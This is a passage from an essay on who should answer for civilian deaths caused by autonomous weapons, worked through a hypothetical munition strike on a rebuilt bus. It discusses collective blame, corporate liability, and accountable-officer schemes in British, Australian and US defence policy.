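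The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not be read as requiring companies or states to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

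In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the experts to make the text stricter by restoring a rule that limits autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use before the attack. The rule would protect that bus, because armies could not set a weapon to attack buses at all. It would not have protected the rebuilt bus on the supply road, because the army was already aiming only at military trucks.

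On November 21, 2026, the Convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. It is therefore undecided whether any new rules on accountability will be legally binding.

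### The missing companies

A week before that decision, Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticized the experts' report for assigning no responsibility to the technology companies that build these weapons and guard their commercial secrets. Once the enemy jams a drone, only what people did before launch can count towards liability, and much of that work happens inside companies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them.

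In 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which hardly any state has ratified. The protocol would let a future African court try companies, though not states, for international crimes. The court could attribute knowledge to a company even if the relevant information was divided among its staff, a rule close to the collective knowledge doctrine in the Bank of New England case.

The criticism is right about the gap, but company liability would not suit every case equally well. In the bus case, the company built what the army had asked for and disclosed the weakness, and the army chose the error rate. Making the company pay would let the army buy a cheaper weapon and leave the company with the cost of that choice. The argument for liability is much stronger when a company hides test results, or when it alone can read the munition's records and retrain its software. If such a company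 learns of an error involving one rebuilt bus and sends out no correction, it bears a large share of the responsibility for the next such error.

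## Whether an organization can fairly bear the blame

In May 2024 a public inquiry reported that Britain's National Health Service had given contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite knowing the risk, and that the state had covered this up. Doctors, managers and politicians had all made mistakes, but many had contributed only a little or understood only part of what was happening. Storrs-Fox thinks the British state may be the only agent fully to blame. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, apologized on the state's behalf for a scandal that had begun before he was born. Supporters of collective responsibility think an army should answer in a similar way for deaths like those on the bus.

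### The argument from the remainder

Their argument starts from the blame that seems to be left over once every individual has received a fair share. Applied to the bus, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The fourteen deaths call for more blame than all the individuals together deserve.
2. The army is an agent of a kind that can deserve blame.
3. The army controlled its use of the munition.
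4. The army should have known that the munition might attack a rebuilt bus.
5. So the remaining blame belongs to the army.

Most opponents deny that any blame is missing. According to Da Silva, Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage", because the harm AI does results from the recklessness or malice of its developers or users. Lars Moen and Himmelreich think a case, properly described, usually includes some individual with enough control to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller would say that deaths within a reasonable, agreed level of risk may not call for blame.

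Other opponents accept that some blame is left unassigned but deny that the army should bear it. Velasquez denies that an organization can deserve blame. By contrast, Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, points out that we also blame groups that lack some of the capacities of a full group agent. Anyone who thinks that control must last until the moment of attack will deny that the army had control, since nobody could redirect the munition after launch.

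The warning in the army's own manual is strong evidence that it should have known the munition could make this error. The case against the army would be much weaker if no reasonable test could have revealed the problem.

Even if all four premises are true, an organization may deserve less blame than people think the harm warrants. Suppose the army was only slightly careless in failing to keep its test plan and its manual consistent. If we blame it exactly as much as it deserves, the families may still feel that fourteen deaths warrant more. Da Silva allows that the blame individuals and groups deserve, even added together, may be less than we intuitively think is due.

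The army is at fault if it can deserve blame, controlled its use of the munition and should have known better, whether or not the lawyer and the tester are also at fault. The case against it therefore does not depend on the claim about missing blame. A shortage of individual blame is a reason to investigate the army, but not evidence that it did anything wrong. In the bus case, there is fairly good evidence that the army was careless.

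John Danaher would question the assumption that if no individual can be blamed, something else must be. His *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some choices are tragic, meaning they do harm whatever we decide, and that it can be better to hand them to a machine even if nobody can then be responsible for the result. This might apply to a missile defense system that has six interceptors for ten incoming missiles. It does not help the army here, because the choice between a truck and a bus had a right answer that the army could have found.

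### Taylor's doubts

In 2021 Taylor hoped that group agents could take on responsibility that no individual could fairly bear, but by 2024 Taylor was much more sceptical. Taylor now argued against the view that we have less to fear from AI because groups can be responsible when individuals are not. According to Taylor, the existing philosophical models of collective responsibility either do not fit the way people use AI or yield responsibility that is not enough to remove the problems we associate with having nobody to blame. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Wood (2024) found the philosophical questions interesting but insisted that anyone discussing them keep in view the realities of war and of military institutions.

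The bus case is hard to fit to either form of collective responsibility. Joint responsibility requires people who act together, and the labeller and the commander hardly did. Blaming a group agent requires a single organization, but the army and the designer's employer may be two, with the fault lying in their dealings with each other.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that only organizations with their own way of making decisions can deserve blame and have duties. As a group, people who use plastic caused the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a huge area of floating waste, though it would still be there if any one of them had never used plastic. But they cannot make decisions as a group, so the group cannot deserve blame or have a duty to clean it up. The plastics lobby has a common goal but makes no decisions of its own either, so Collins prefers to blame each lobbyist for joining in.

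An army is such an organization. But Collins thinks an organization can lack the power to do what it should, because it depends on its members to act. An alliance headquarters, for example, has only the powers that member states have given it, and may be unable to make one of them retest a munition. The members then have their own duties to do what they can to enable the organization to act and to ensure that it does. A government that has kept its alliance too weak to insist on tests cannot reasonably complain that the alliance didn't require them.

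### What we lose if nobody is to blame

Taylor's other difficulty remains even when a single army is clearly at fault. Whether blaming the army is useful depends on why we want someone to blame.

Blaming an organization does little to satisfy people who want the guilty to suffer. Danaher has called this problem a retribution gap, and Da Silva notes that a corporation cannot fill a gap that calls for physical punishment, because it cannot feel pain. The nearest equivalent is to abolish the organization. Canada disbanded its Airborne Regiment in 1995, after some of its soldiers had tortured a Somali teenager, Shidane Arone, to death and videos of the regiment's hazing had become public. Soldiers who had no part in the killing or the hazing also lost their regiment. No country will abolish its whole army in response to something like the bus case. But retribution was never a good reason for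 blaming anyone in that case, since nobody meant to hurt the passengers.

Deterrence is more promising, because the people who run an army care about budgets and reputations. But a penalty deters less when the army is less likely to have to pay it. Under Crootof's scheme, a payment of $3 million for each wrong target made it worth spending up to $9,000 more per munition on a video link. If victims could prove only one case in ten, the link would be worth $900. The link would also record evidence against the army, which gives the army a reason to do without it.

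Sparrow wanted relatives to be able to learn who decided and why. An army can often answer those questions better than any of the seven people could, because it has the manual, the test plan and the records of how it set the error limit. It can also apologize. Da Silva doubts whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologize for something the company did before they arrived. That seems right if the executive is apologizing as an individual, but Sunak was speaking for a state that had existed throughout. A worse problem is that an army could apologize without admitting anything, by expressing regret for the loss of life in the same words it would use after a landslide. It should tell the families that its manual contained a warning about modified vehicles and that it tested none of the kind the victims were riding in.

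Investigators can learn from a mistake without blaming anyone, so learning may suffer least. Blame can still create pressure to act on what they learned. The 2021 paper about the dozen pilots and the typing error points out that only an organization's members can feel this pressure, and each may expect somebody else to start the reform. This is a fair objection to an army that accepts blame in general terms and then does nothing. It has less force if the legislature refuses to pay for more munitions until the army has tested them on rebuilt buses.

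Taylor therefore seems right about retribution, but too pessimistic about what an army can give the victims. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes a more general rule. We should fill a gap only if:

- it arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm;
- it is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise;
- somebody can address the harm;
- addressing it would serve one of the purposes of responsibility;
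- there is a reason to call on a particular person to do so; and
- nothing else would achieve the same purpose.

The last condition matters most in the case of the bus. We have to hold the army responsible because the families have a claim to an admission of fault, and only the army can make it. Their need for money would not require this, since a public fund could compensate them without anyone accepting blame.

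### Who pays when a state is at fault

An army gets its money from the state, which gets most of its money from taxpayers. The $325 million that the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay in 2022 comes to about $7 for each Ugandan. About half of them had not been born when Ugandan troops left Congo in 2003.

Nobody should blame a Ugandan teenager for that war, but people can owe money without deserving blame. The same teenager will help repay loans the government took out years ago, and will use roads those loans paid for. If people inherit the benefits of belonging to a state, it is not obviously unfair that they inherit some of its debts. This defense is weaker in a dictatorship, where most people had no say in the war and may have gained nothing from the state that fought it.

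The 2021 paper supports the charge of unfairness with a story about a car company. An engineer thinks a new ignition switch is unsafe and votes against it. She appeals to her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a blog post, and the company demotes her. The switch later kills six drivers. If a company's blame passes down to its members, some of it passes to her, which is plainly unjust. The paper adds that if each member's share is small enough to be fair to her, it will be too small to make anyone reform the company.

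That dilemma arises only if blame has to pass down to the members. A fine may cost the engineer her bonus without anyone thinking worse of her. The members then bear a burden without being blamed, and placing that burden where it will have an effect can create pressure for reform. Suppose a state owes the bus families $14 million. If the treasury pays, each of 20 million taxpayers loses 70 cents and the army loses nothing. Taking the money from the army's training budget would put soldiers in more danger, and probably civilians as well. If the money comes from the munition program's $200 million budget, the program loses 7%, and its managers will want to know why. The program's budget seems the best choice, provided the managers cannot make up the loss by cutting tests.

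The philosopher Niël Conradie argued in 2023 that we should think about autonomous weapons in much this way, as parts of larger collectives. We can hold the collective responsible and then distribute the burdens that follow. Ordinary people may find this natural, since *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that they already spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. However, a munition cannot pay, apologize or lose a promotion. If we assign it a share of the responsibility, either the humans still carry all the burdens or the victims receive less redress.

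### Smith's separate sanctions

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, objects that most accounts of collective responsibility treat it as a single thing. He separates criminal liability, liability to pay compensation, damage to a career and public censure, which need not all fall on the same people. A weapon's maker might compensate the victims while the commander loses a promotion and somebody else stands trial.

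Smith wants institutions to assign these sanctions according to what is fair and effective, and gives three reasons for not starting from what each individual deserves. First, the task is too hard for individuals. If a drone clearing a room ahead of soldiers shoots someone in a split second, using radar and laser data that no human could follow at that speed, it is unreasonable to expect the commander to step in. Second, institutions choose the tools and training that shape what soldiers can see and do. Third, some of the values at stake depend on institutions. Civilians are not secure if their safety depends on each soldier's good character, because they also need some assurance that an armed force will answer for abusing its power.

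To find fair rules, Smith borrows the veil of ignorance from the philosopher John Rawls. People behind the veil choose the rules without knowing whether they will be a defense minister, an arms company executive or a young lieutenant who has to decide whether to launch. Someone who expected to be the minister might put all the blame on the lieutenant. People who did not know their role would want the minister and the executive to face consequences too, so that both take care to supply a weapon the lieutenant can trust. But they would not excuse the lieutenant entirely, because they might turn out to be the minister or the executive, who would then answer for the lieutenant's choices.

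Smith leaves the final assignment open. For the bus, we can at least rule out prison for honest mistakes. With an error rate of 1.5 in a hundred, a commander who orders twenty launches has a 26% chance of hitting at least one wrong target, however careful the commander is. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-four chance of prison for doing a job properly. A plausible set of rules might look like this:

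| Sanction | Who bears it | Why people might agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal punishment | None of the seven, but anyone who had hidden a warning or a test result | Anyone can avoid it by being honest |
| Compensation | The army, from the munition's budget | The army can spread the cost over many launches, and the families need not find out which office failed |
| Career loss | Whoever had the job of matching the test plan to the manual, or the officials who should have given someone that job | They had time to think and the power to fix the problem |
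| Public censure | The army | The fault was in how it organized its tests |

The procedure Smith describes has a flaw. The veil hides people's places in the system that makes and uses the weapon, but the bus passengers have no place in that system. Ministers, executives and lieutenants could agree on rules that are fair to one another and place little burden on any of them. Smith does count protecting civilians among the system's purposes, but it would be safer to have the people behind the veil suppose that they might be on the bus. They would then probably want compensation without proof of fault, and an investigator from outside the army.

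Smith calls this a political conception of responsibility and means it to supplement the ordinary kind, but it may not be responsibility at all. Da Silva warns that treating people as if they were responsible may not close the gap. Whether that matters depends on the sanction. An army can pay compensation without being to blame, just as an insurer can pay for a burnt house without having set the fire. Moving an officer to another post may be only a precaution. But convicting or publicly censuring people expresses blame, and if they did nothing wrong, it is a false accusation, even if it is useful and we drew up the rules fairly. Smith's method can therefore settle who pays for the bus, but not who is guilty. The army deserves the censure in the table only because it should have known better.

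### Whether collective blame is an alibi

Critics of collective responsibility fear that it will let guilty individuals escape blame. They can point to Boeing, which Storrs-Fox uses as an example of a culpable group. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the aviation regulator. Most of that money went to airlines. Prosecutors tried only one individual, a technical pilot, and the jury acquitted him.

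People who defend blaming organizations usually argue, correctly, that blame is not a fixed sum, so blaming a company does not reduce the blame its managers deserve. Canada disbanded the Airborne Regiment, and a court-martial sentenced one of its soldiers to five years in prison for his part in killing Shidane Arone, but neither penalty made the other less deserved.

However, investigators' time and public attention are limited. Once a company has settled, prosecutors have less reason to read its emails, and an army that announces a "systemic failure" may treat the matter as closed. A settlement with an organization should therefore never end the inquiry into its members. The organization should get a lighter penalty only if it hands over its records, including those that show which officials ignored a warning.

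### Schwarz on responsible AI

Elke Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, objects more broadly to making responsibility a matter for institutions. Armed forces and researchers discuss how to build "responsible AI" and achieve responsibility by design. Schwarz grants that this work is important but thinks it mostly concerns whether weapons comply with the law, and lawful acts can still be wrong. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin terms for pledging something in return, and for Schwarz it means answering to other people and treating everyone whom force affects as a human being instead of a datapoint. Schwarz thinks a label as flexible as "responsible AI" risks "hollowing out" that idea.

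The army, for example, set a limit of two wrong targets in a hundred. The designer built the munition to meet that limit, the tester measured against it, and the commander relied on it. Each could claim to have acted responsibly without having to think about who would be in the two wrongly targeted vehicles.

Smith describes how defense consultants test tactics in computer simulations, and how the results indirectly influence doctrine and what the armed forces buy. The simulations Smith saw contained no civilians at all. Smith concludes that consultants and others with power in the system should face consequences, not just the lieutenant. Schwarz would go further and ask whether "what we are doing right now" is likely to lead to a more violent future.

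Schwarz is right to distrust the slogans, but a word's origin is little evidence of who can be responsible, and the law requires more than Schwarz's contrast suggests. An army that took its legal duty of precaution seriously would have asked people in the region what they drive. The distance between those who use force and those who suffer it is also much older than AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) traces it back through precision weapons and strategic bombing to long-range artillery, and argues that AI speeds up this trend without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs it.

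The army could answer the bus families by inviting them to question the people who set the error limit and approved the test plan, rather than by issuing a compliance report. Those people may not deserve much blame as individuals, but they could explain what the army knew and admit what it failed to check.

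## Naming one officer as accountable

An army can try to settle in advance who will answer for a weapon by appointing a designated accountable officer, who is answerable for a mistake however many other people contributed to it. This officer need not be the commander who orders the attack, though some writers think that commander is responsible anyway. The officer can also be held accountable when no one has committed a crime, whereas command responsibility requires one.

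Armed forces that promise accountability often leave open what the officer has agreed to. There are at least three possibilities:

- *Oversight.* The officer must make sure that other people test, restrict and monitor the weapon properly, and is at fault only for doing this job badly.
- *Explanation.* The officer must find out what went wrong and explain it to the victims, a parliament or a court, whether or not the officer was at fault.
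- *Punishment without fault.* The officer agrees to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapon does, even if nobody could have prevented it.

Suppose the army in the bus case had appointed an officer who then did everything a careful person could. If the officer had agreed only to oversee the munition, they would have met their obligation. If they had agreed to explain, they would still owe the families an explanation, and if they had agreed to be punished even without fault, they might go to prison.

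### The Nimrod and the duty holders

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe in a compartment with no fire protection. This danger had existed for many years.

The government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concentrated on the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to identify every serious hazard and show that it was under control. BAE Systems did most of the analysis, a team at the Ministry of Defence managed the project, and the company QinetiQ gave independent advice. Haddon-Cave found that careful work would have revealed the danger, but many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. BAE left many hazards unresolved, the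 ministry's team did not notice, and QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cost-cutting and reorganization, which had spread responsibility for airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly) so widely that nobody clearly held it. He still criticized ten people by name, including a retired general and a retired air chief marshal.

In 2010 the ministry set up a separate regulator for military flying and began to appoint duty holders at three levels. A delivery duty holder usually commands an air station, an operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. Each is personally responsible for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who cannot do so must stop the flying or refer the risk upwards.

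There is some evidence that officers use their power to stop flying. In April 2014 the Royal Air Force grounded all its air cadets' gliders because it could not be sure the aircraft were airworthy, and many cadets could not glide for years. But the power to stop flying does not ensure that aircraft get safety equipment. When two Tornado jets collided over Scotland in 2012, killing three people, neither had a collision warning system, although the Ministry of Defence had been considering one for more than a decade.

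It is much harder to show that duty holders have saved lives, because accidents like the Nimrod's are rare. An air force that used to lose one aircraft to poor airworthiness every ten years, on average, would have a 37% chance of going ten years without such a loss even if the reform achieved nothing. It would be more informative to know how often duty holders restrict flying, and whether their superiors then overrule them.

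### Responsible AI senior officers

Britain has adopted a weaker form of this arrangement for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires each of the ministry's main organizations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The RAISO must ensure that every AI project in the organization has suitable checks. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organization's RAISO must understand and accept the risk. The riskiest projects need approval from one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, from a minister. If a system in use behaves unacceptably, the organization must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

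However, a RAISO is not accountable for any particular weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and excludes responsibility for assuring or deploying individual systems. Seventeen organizations have a RAISO, among them the Army, the Hydrographic Office and a steelmaker. The Army's RAISO oversees the use of AI across the service, so could not fairly be held accountable for one line in a munition's manual. All the RAISOs reported that their greatest difficulty was finding enough qualified staff.

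Another part of JSP 936 is more useful in the bus case because it requires organizations to identify who is responsible for each thing that contributes to a system's behaviour, such as the correctness of its training data. Under that requirement, somebody would have been responsible for the labelling guide.

The 2024 directive still seems to be in force. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials were considering updating the policy in December 2025, possibly with clearer governance. Panel members suggested publishing case studies showing who besides the RAISOs makes decisions. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, reports that the ministry's AI centre issued a handbook in 2026. The handbook keeps the RAISOs but does not expect suppliers to appoint their own, so a contractor like the designer's employer could still have nobody in that role.

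Australia comes closer to naming one person for each system. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) makes an identifiable Accountable Officer answerable for an AI system at each stage of its life. The officer must document and accept the system's risks and limitations, choose a suitable form of human control and make sure users have the right training. The officer remains accountable for delegated tasks, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

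The policy states that these officers "will always be accountable" for the use of AI and its outcomes, but does not specify whether this means explaining a disaster or accepting punishment for it. The Accountable Officer also changes as a system moves from purchase to service. After an attack like the one on the bus, the families might meet an officer who had taken over the month before. That officer could explain what the handover documents contained, but could not fairly be blamed for a test plan that a predecessor had approved.

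### Senior review in the United States

American policy relies more on approval by a group than on one accountable officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reports that the current version clarifies which autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Three top officials must approve the weapon at both stages. The commanders and operators who use it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

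The reviews give senior officials two chances to stop a bad weapon, but they can also create the problem of many hands at the top. Each of the three officials can point out that the other two agreed, and all three depend on the same test results. Outsiders may not learn that a review took place, and a victim's family cannot ask officials to explain an approval that the government will not acknowledge. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused for months to tell a reporter whether it had approved any weapon this way.

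A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but no new version has been widely reported. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of human judgment. In the bus case, the army needed more time for testing.

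In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to Congress's annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Keeping a human in authority is worthwhile, but it does not settle who is accountable if a warning never reaches the commander.

### Signing before the mission

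In a chapter on meaningful human command, Kate Devitt proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before a particular mission, authorizing what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

Devitt considers three situations: a person may have to supervise many machines at once, a cyber defense may act faster than anyone can follow, and an underwater vehicle may do so little for weeks that its supervisors stop paying attention. Before signing, the commander would work through the mission in simulation, slowing the fast systems and speeding up the slow ones. The commander would also have to consider what the system will not do. For example, an autonomous vessel on a secret patrol might pass a stranded boat full of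 people, and someone should decide beforehand whether it reveals itself to help them.

A commander's signature alone does not make a directive valid. In medicine, a directive may be invalid if the patient signed it because of missing or misleading information, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. They must receive the relevant facts, be free from coercion and be able to reason about probabilities. By this standard, a directive from the supply-road commander would have been worth little, because the commander did not know what the trials had left out.

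Devitt admits that much evidence shows advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. War is no more predictable, but Devitt answers that armies, unlike doctors, can limit the system to a few functions they have planned for.

A deeper weakness of the analogy is that a patient's signature carries moral weight because it concerns the patient's own body, while a commander signs for other people's lives. An advance control directive can show what the commander knew and accepted, which would help an investigator, but it cannot make the risk to the passengers on the bus acceptable, because they had not agreed to it.

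### Whether an officer can agree to be blamed

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, but think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if their only connection to the harm is this agreement. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office. If nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, the army should not use the weapon.

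Sparrow objected to holding commanders responsible by decree, but Champagne and Tonkens can reply that their officer volunteers. Consent makes some burdens fair. If you guarantee a friend's loan and the friend cannot repay it, you owe the bank money even though you did nothing wrong.

But you cannot take on a friend's guilt in the same way. If the friend robs a bank, offering to serve the sentence does not make you a robber, and a court that accepted the offer would imprison an innocent person. Blame is a judgment about what someone did or failed to do, and an agreement cannot change those facts. A blank check could therefore make it fair for an officer to lose money or a post, but not for others to blame the officer for killing the passengers.

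Punishment without fault also gives the officer poor incentives. Suppose an officer signs for three hundred launches and will go to prison if any of them hits a wrong target. If the error rate is 1.5%, the chance of prison is about 99%. If the officer cuts the error rate by two thirds, the chance is still 78%. Concealing a mistake could do more to keep the officer out of prison than preventing most mistakes. Sensible people would refuse the post, and those who accepted it might be the ones who expected the army never to enforce the agreement.

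Champagne and Tonkens might welcome the refusals as evidence that the weapon is too dangerous. This is the most attractive part of their proposal, but it works only if officers can refuse without damaging their careers, because a major who knows that promotion depends on signing has not consented very freely.

Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), rejects the blank check but keeps the idea that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do. Kiener thinks such a declaration can make them answerable for harm that AI causes, whether they make it before or after the harm, but cannot make them liable to blame and punishment. Kiener's later article, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), defends the more general idea that people sometimes have to answer for harm that was not their fault.

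This seems right, and it gives the bus families much of what they need. An officer can honestly tell them, "I have to answer to you for this," without confessing to something the officer did not do. But that promise is worth little unless the officer can see the test records, question the people involved and admit what the army got wrong.

An officer can also lose a post without being guilty. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, resigned in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later decided not to blame the government for the invasion. People who take high office generally understand that they may have to leave it after a disaster. But an army should still investigate after an officer resigns, as Britain did after Carrington's resignation.

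### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can get the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the technology and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's inadequate safety procedures. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment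 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault, as the person in a crumple zone often is. Because that person made a real mistake, people lose interest in who designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that rarely needed help.

Devitt (2022) writes about soldiers in this position in a paper on "bad, mad, and cooked" apples. Bad apples know the rules and break them on purpose. Mad apples have lost the ability to judge what they should do. Cooked apples are good soldiers whose superiors have put them in an impossible situation, for instance by giving them an AI system's recommendations without the time or knowledge to question them. Devitt expects society to punish these operators because it wants somebody to be accountable, while the people who create and maintain the systems largely escape punishment.

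Naming a senior officer could protect operators from this, since investigators would have somebody else to question first. But the officer may become a cooked apple too. A colonel might be accountable for a munition but unable to read the manufacturer's records, pay for a test or stop a launch. After a disaster, the army could dismiss the colonel and continue as before. The blame would be unfair because the colonel lacked both knowledge and control.

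### What a fair appointment requires

An army can fairly blame an accountable officer only if it has given the officer the knowledge, control and freedom that blame requires. In the bus case, this would have meant the following.

| What the officer needs | Why | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody can correct a fault they have no way of finding | Access to the manual, the list of tested vehicles and reports from the region, with staff to compare them |
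| Money | An officer who finds a fault but cannot pay to fix it can only complain | A budget for trials on rebuilt buses |
| Power to stop use | A warning is not control if others can ignore it | Authority to keep the munition out of the region until the trials were over |
| Long enough tenure | Those who expect to leave soon can pass problems on | Staying from the test plan until the first attacks |
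| Protection for refusing | A forced signature is not consent | The right to refuse certification without losing a promotion |

Warnings can be lost when the accountable officer changes. Suppose a munition takes six years to develop and each officer stays for two. If one in ten of the remaining warnings is lost at every handover, the fourth officer will have 73% of the original warnings. Australia's rule that officers must document handovers should help if their successors read the documents.

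The British civil service already has a good way to protect officials who refuse. The official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending can object to a minister's plan and insist on a written order. The minister can still go ahead but then takes responsibility, and Parliament's auditor receives a copy of the order. An army could do the same for weapons. A general who overruled the accountable officer would have to sign an order and answer for the decision, and the order would go to someone outside the army.

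None of the current schemes clearly meets all five conditions. Duty holders can halt flying but may be unable to buy what would make it safe. RAISOs are too removed from individual weapons. The Australian policy requires officers to pass on information, but does not itself guarantee them a budget, a minimum term or protection for refusing.

An officer who had all five might well have saved the passengers. An officer responsible for both the manual and the tests would have had good reason to ask which modified vehicles were common where the army planned to fight. Extra trials with these vehicles need not have been expensive. Because of the labelling guide, the software consistently treated some rebuilt buses as trucks, so a few trials would probably have revealed the fault.

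If the officer had the means to check the manual against the tests and never did, blame would be fair, because the appointment made this the officer's job. Before then, it may have been nobody's. If an assistant had made the check and missed the warning, the officer would be to blame only for choosing or supervising the assistant badly. The problem of many hands can therefore recur within the officer's staff on a smaller scale.

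If the munition had instead learned to attack vehicles with roof racks, and no reasonable test would have revealed this, the officer would owe the families an explanation but would not deserve blame. If the officer had refused to certify the munition and a general had ordered its use anyway, the families would have a document naming the general.
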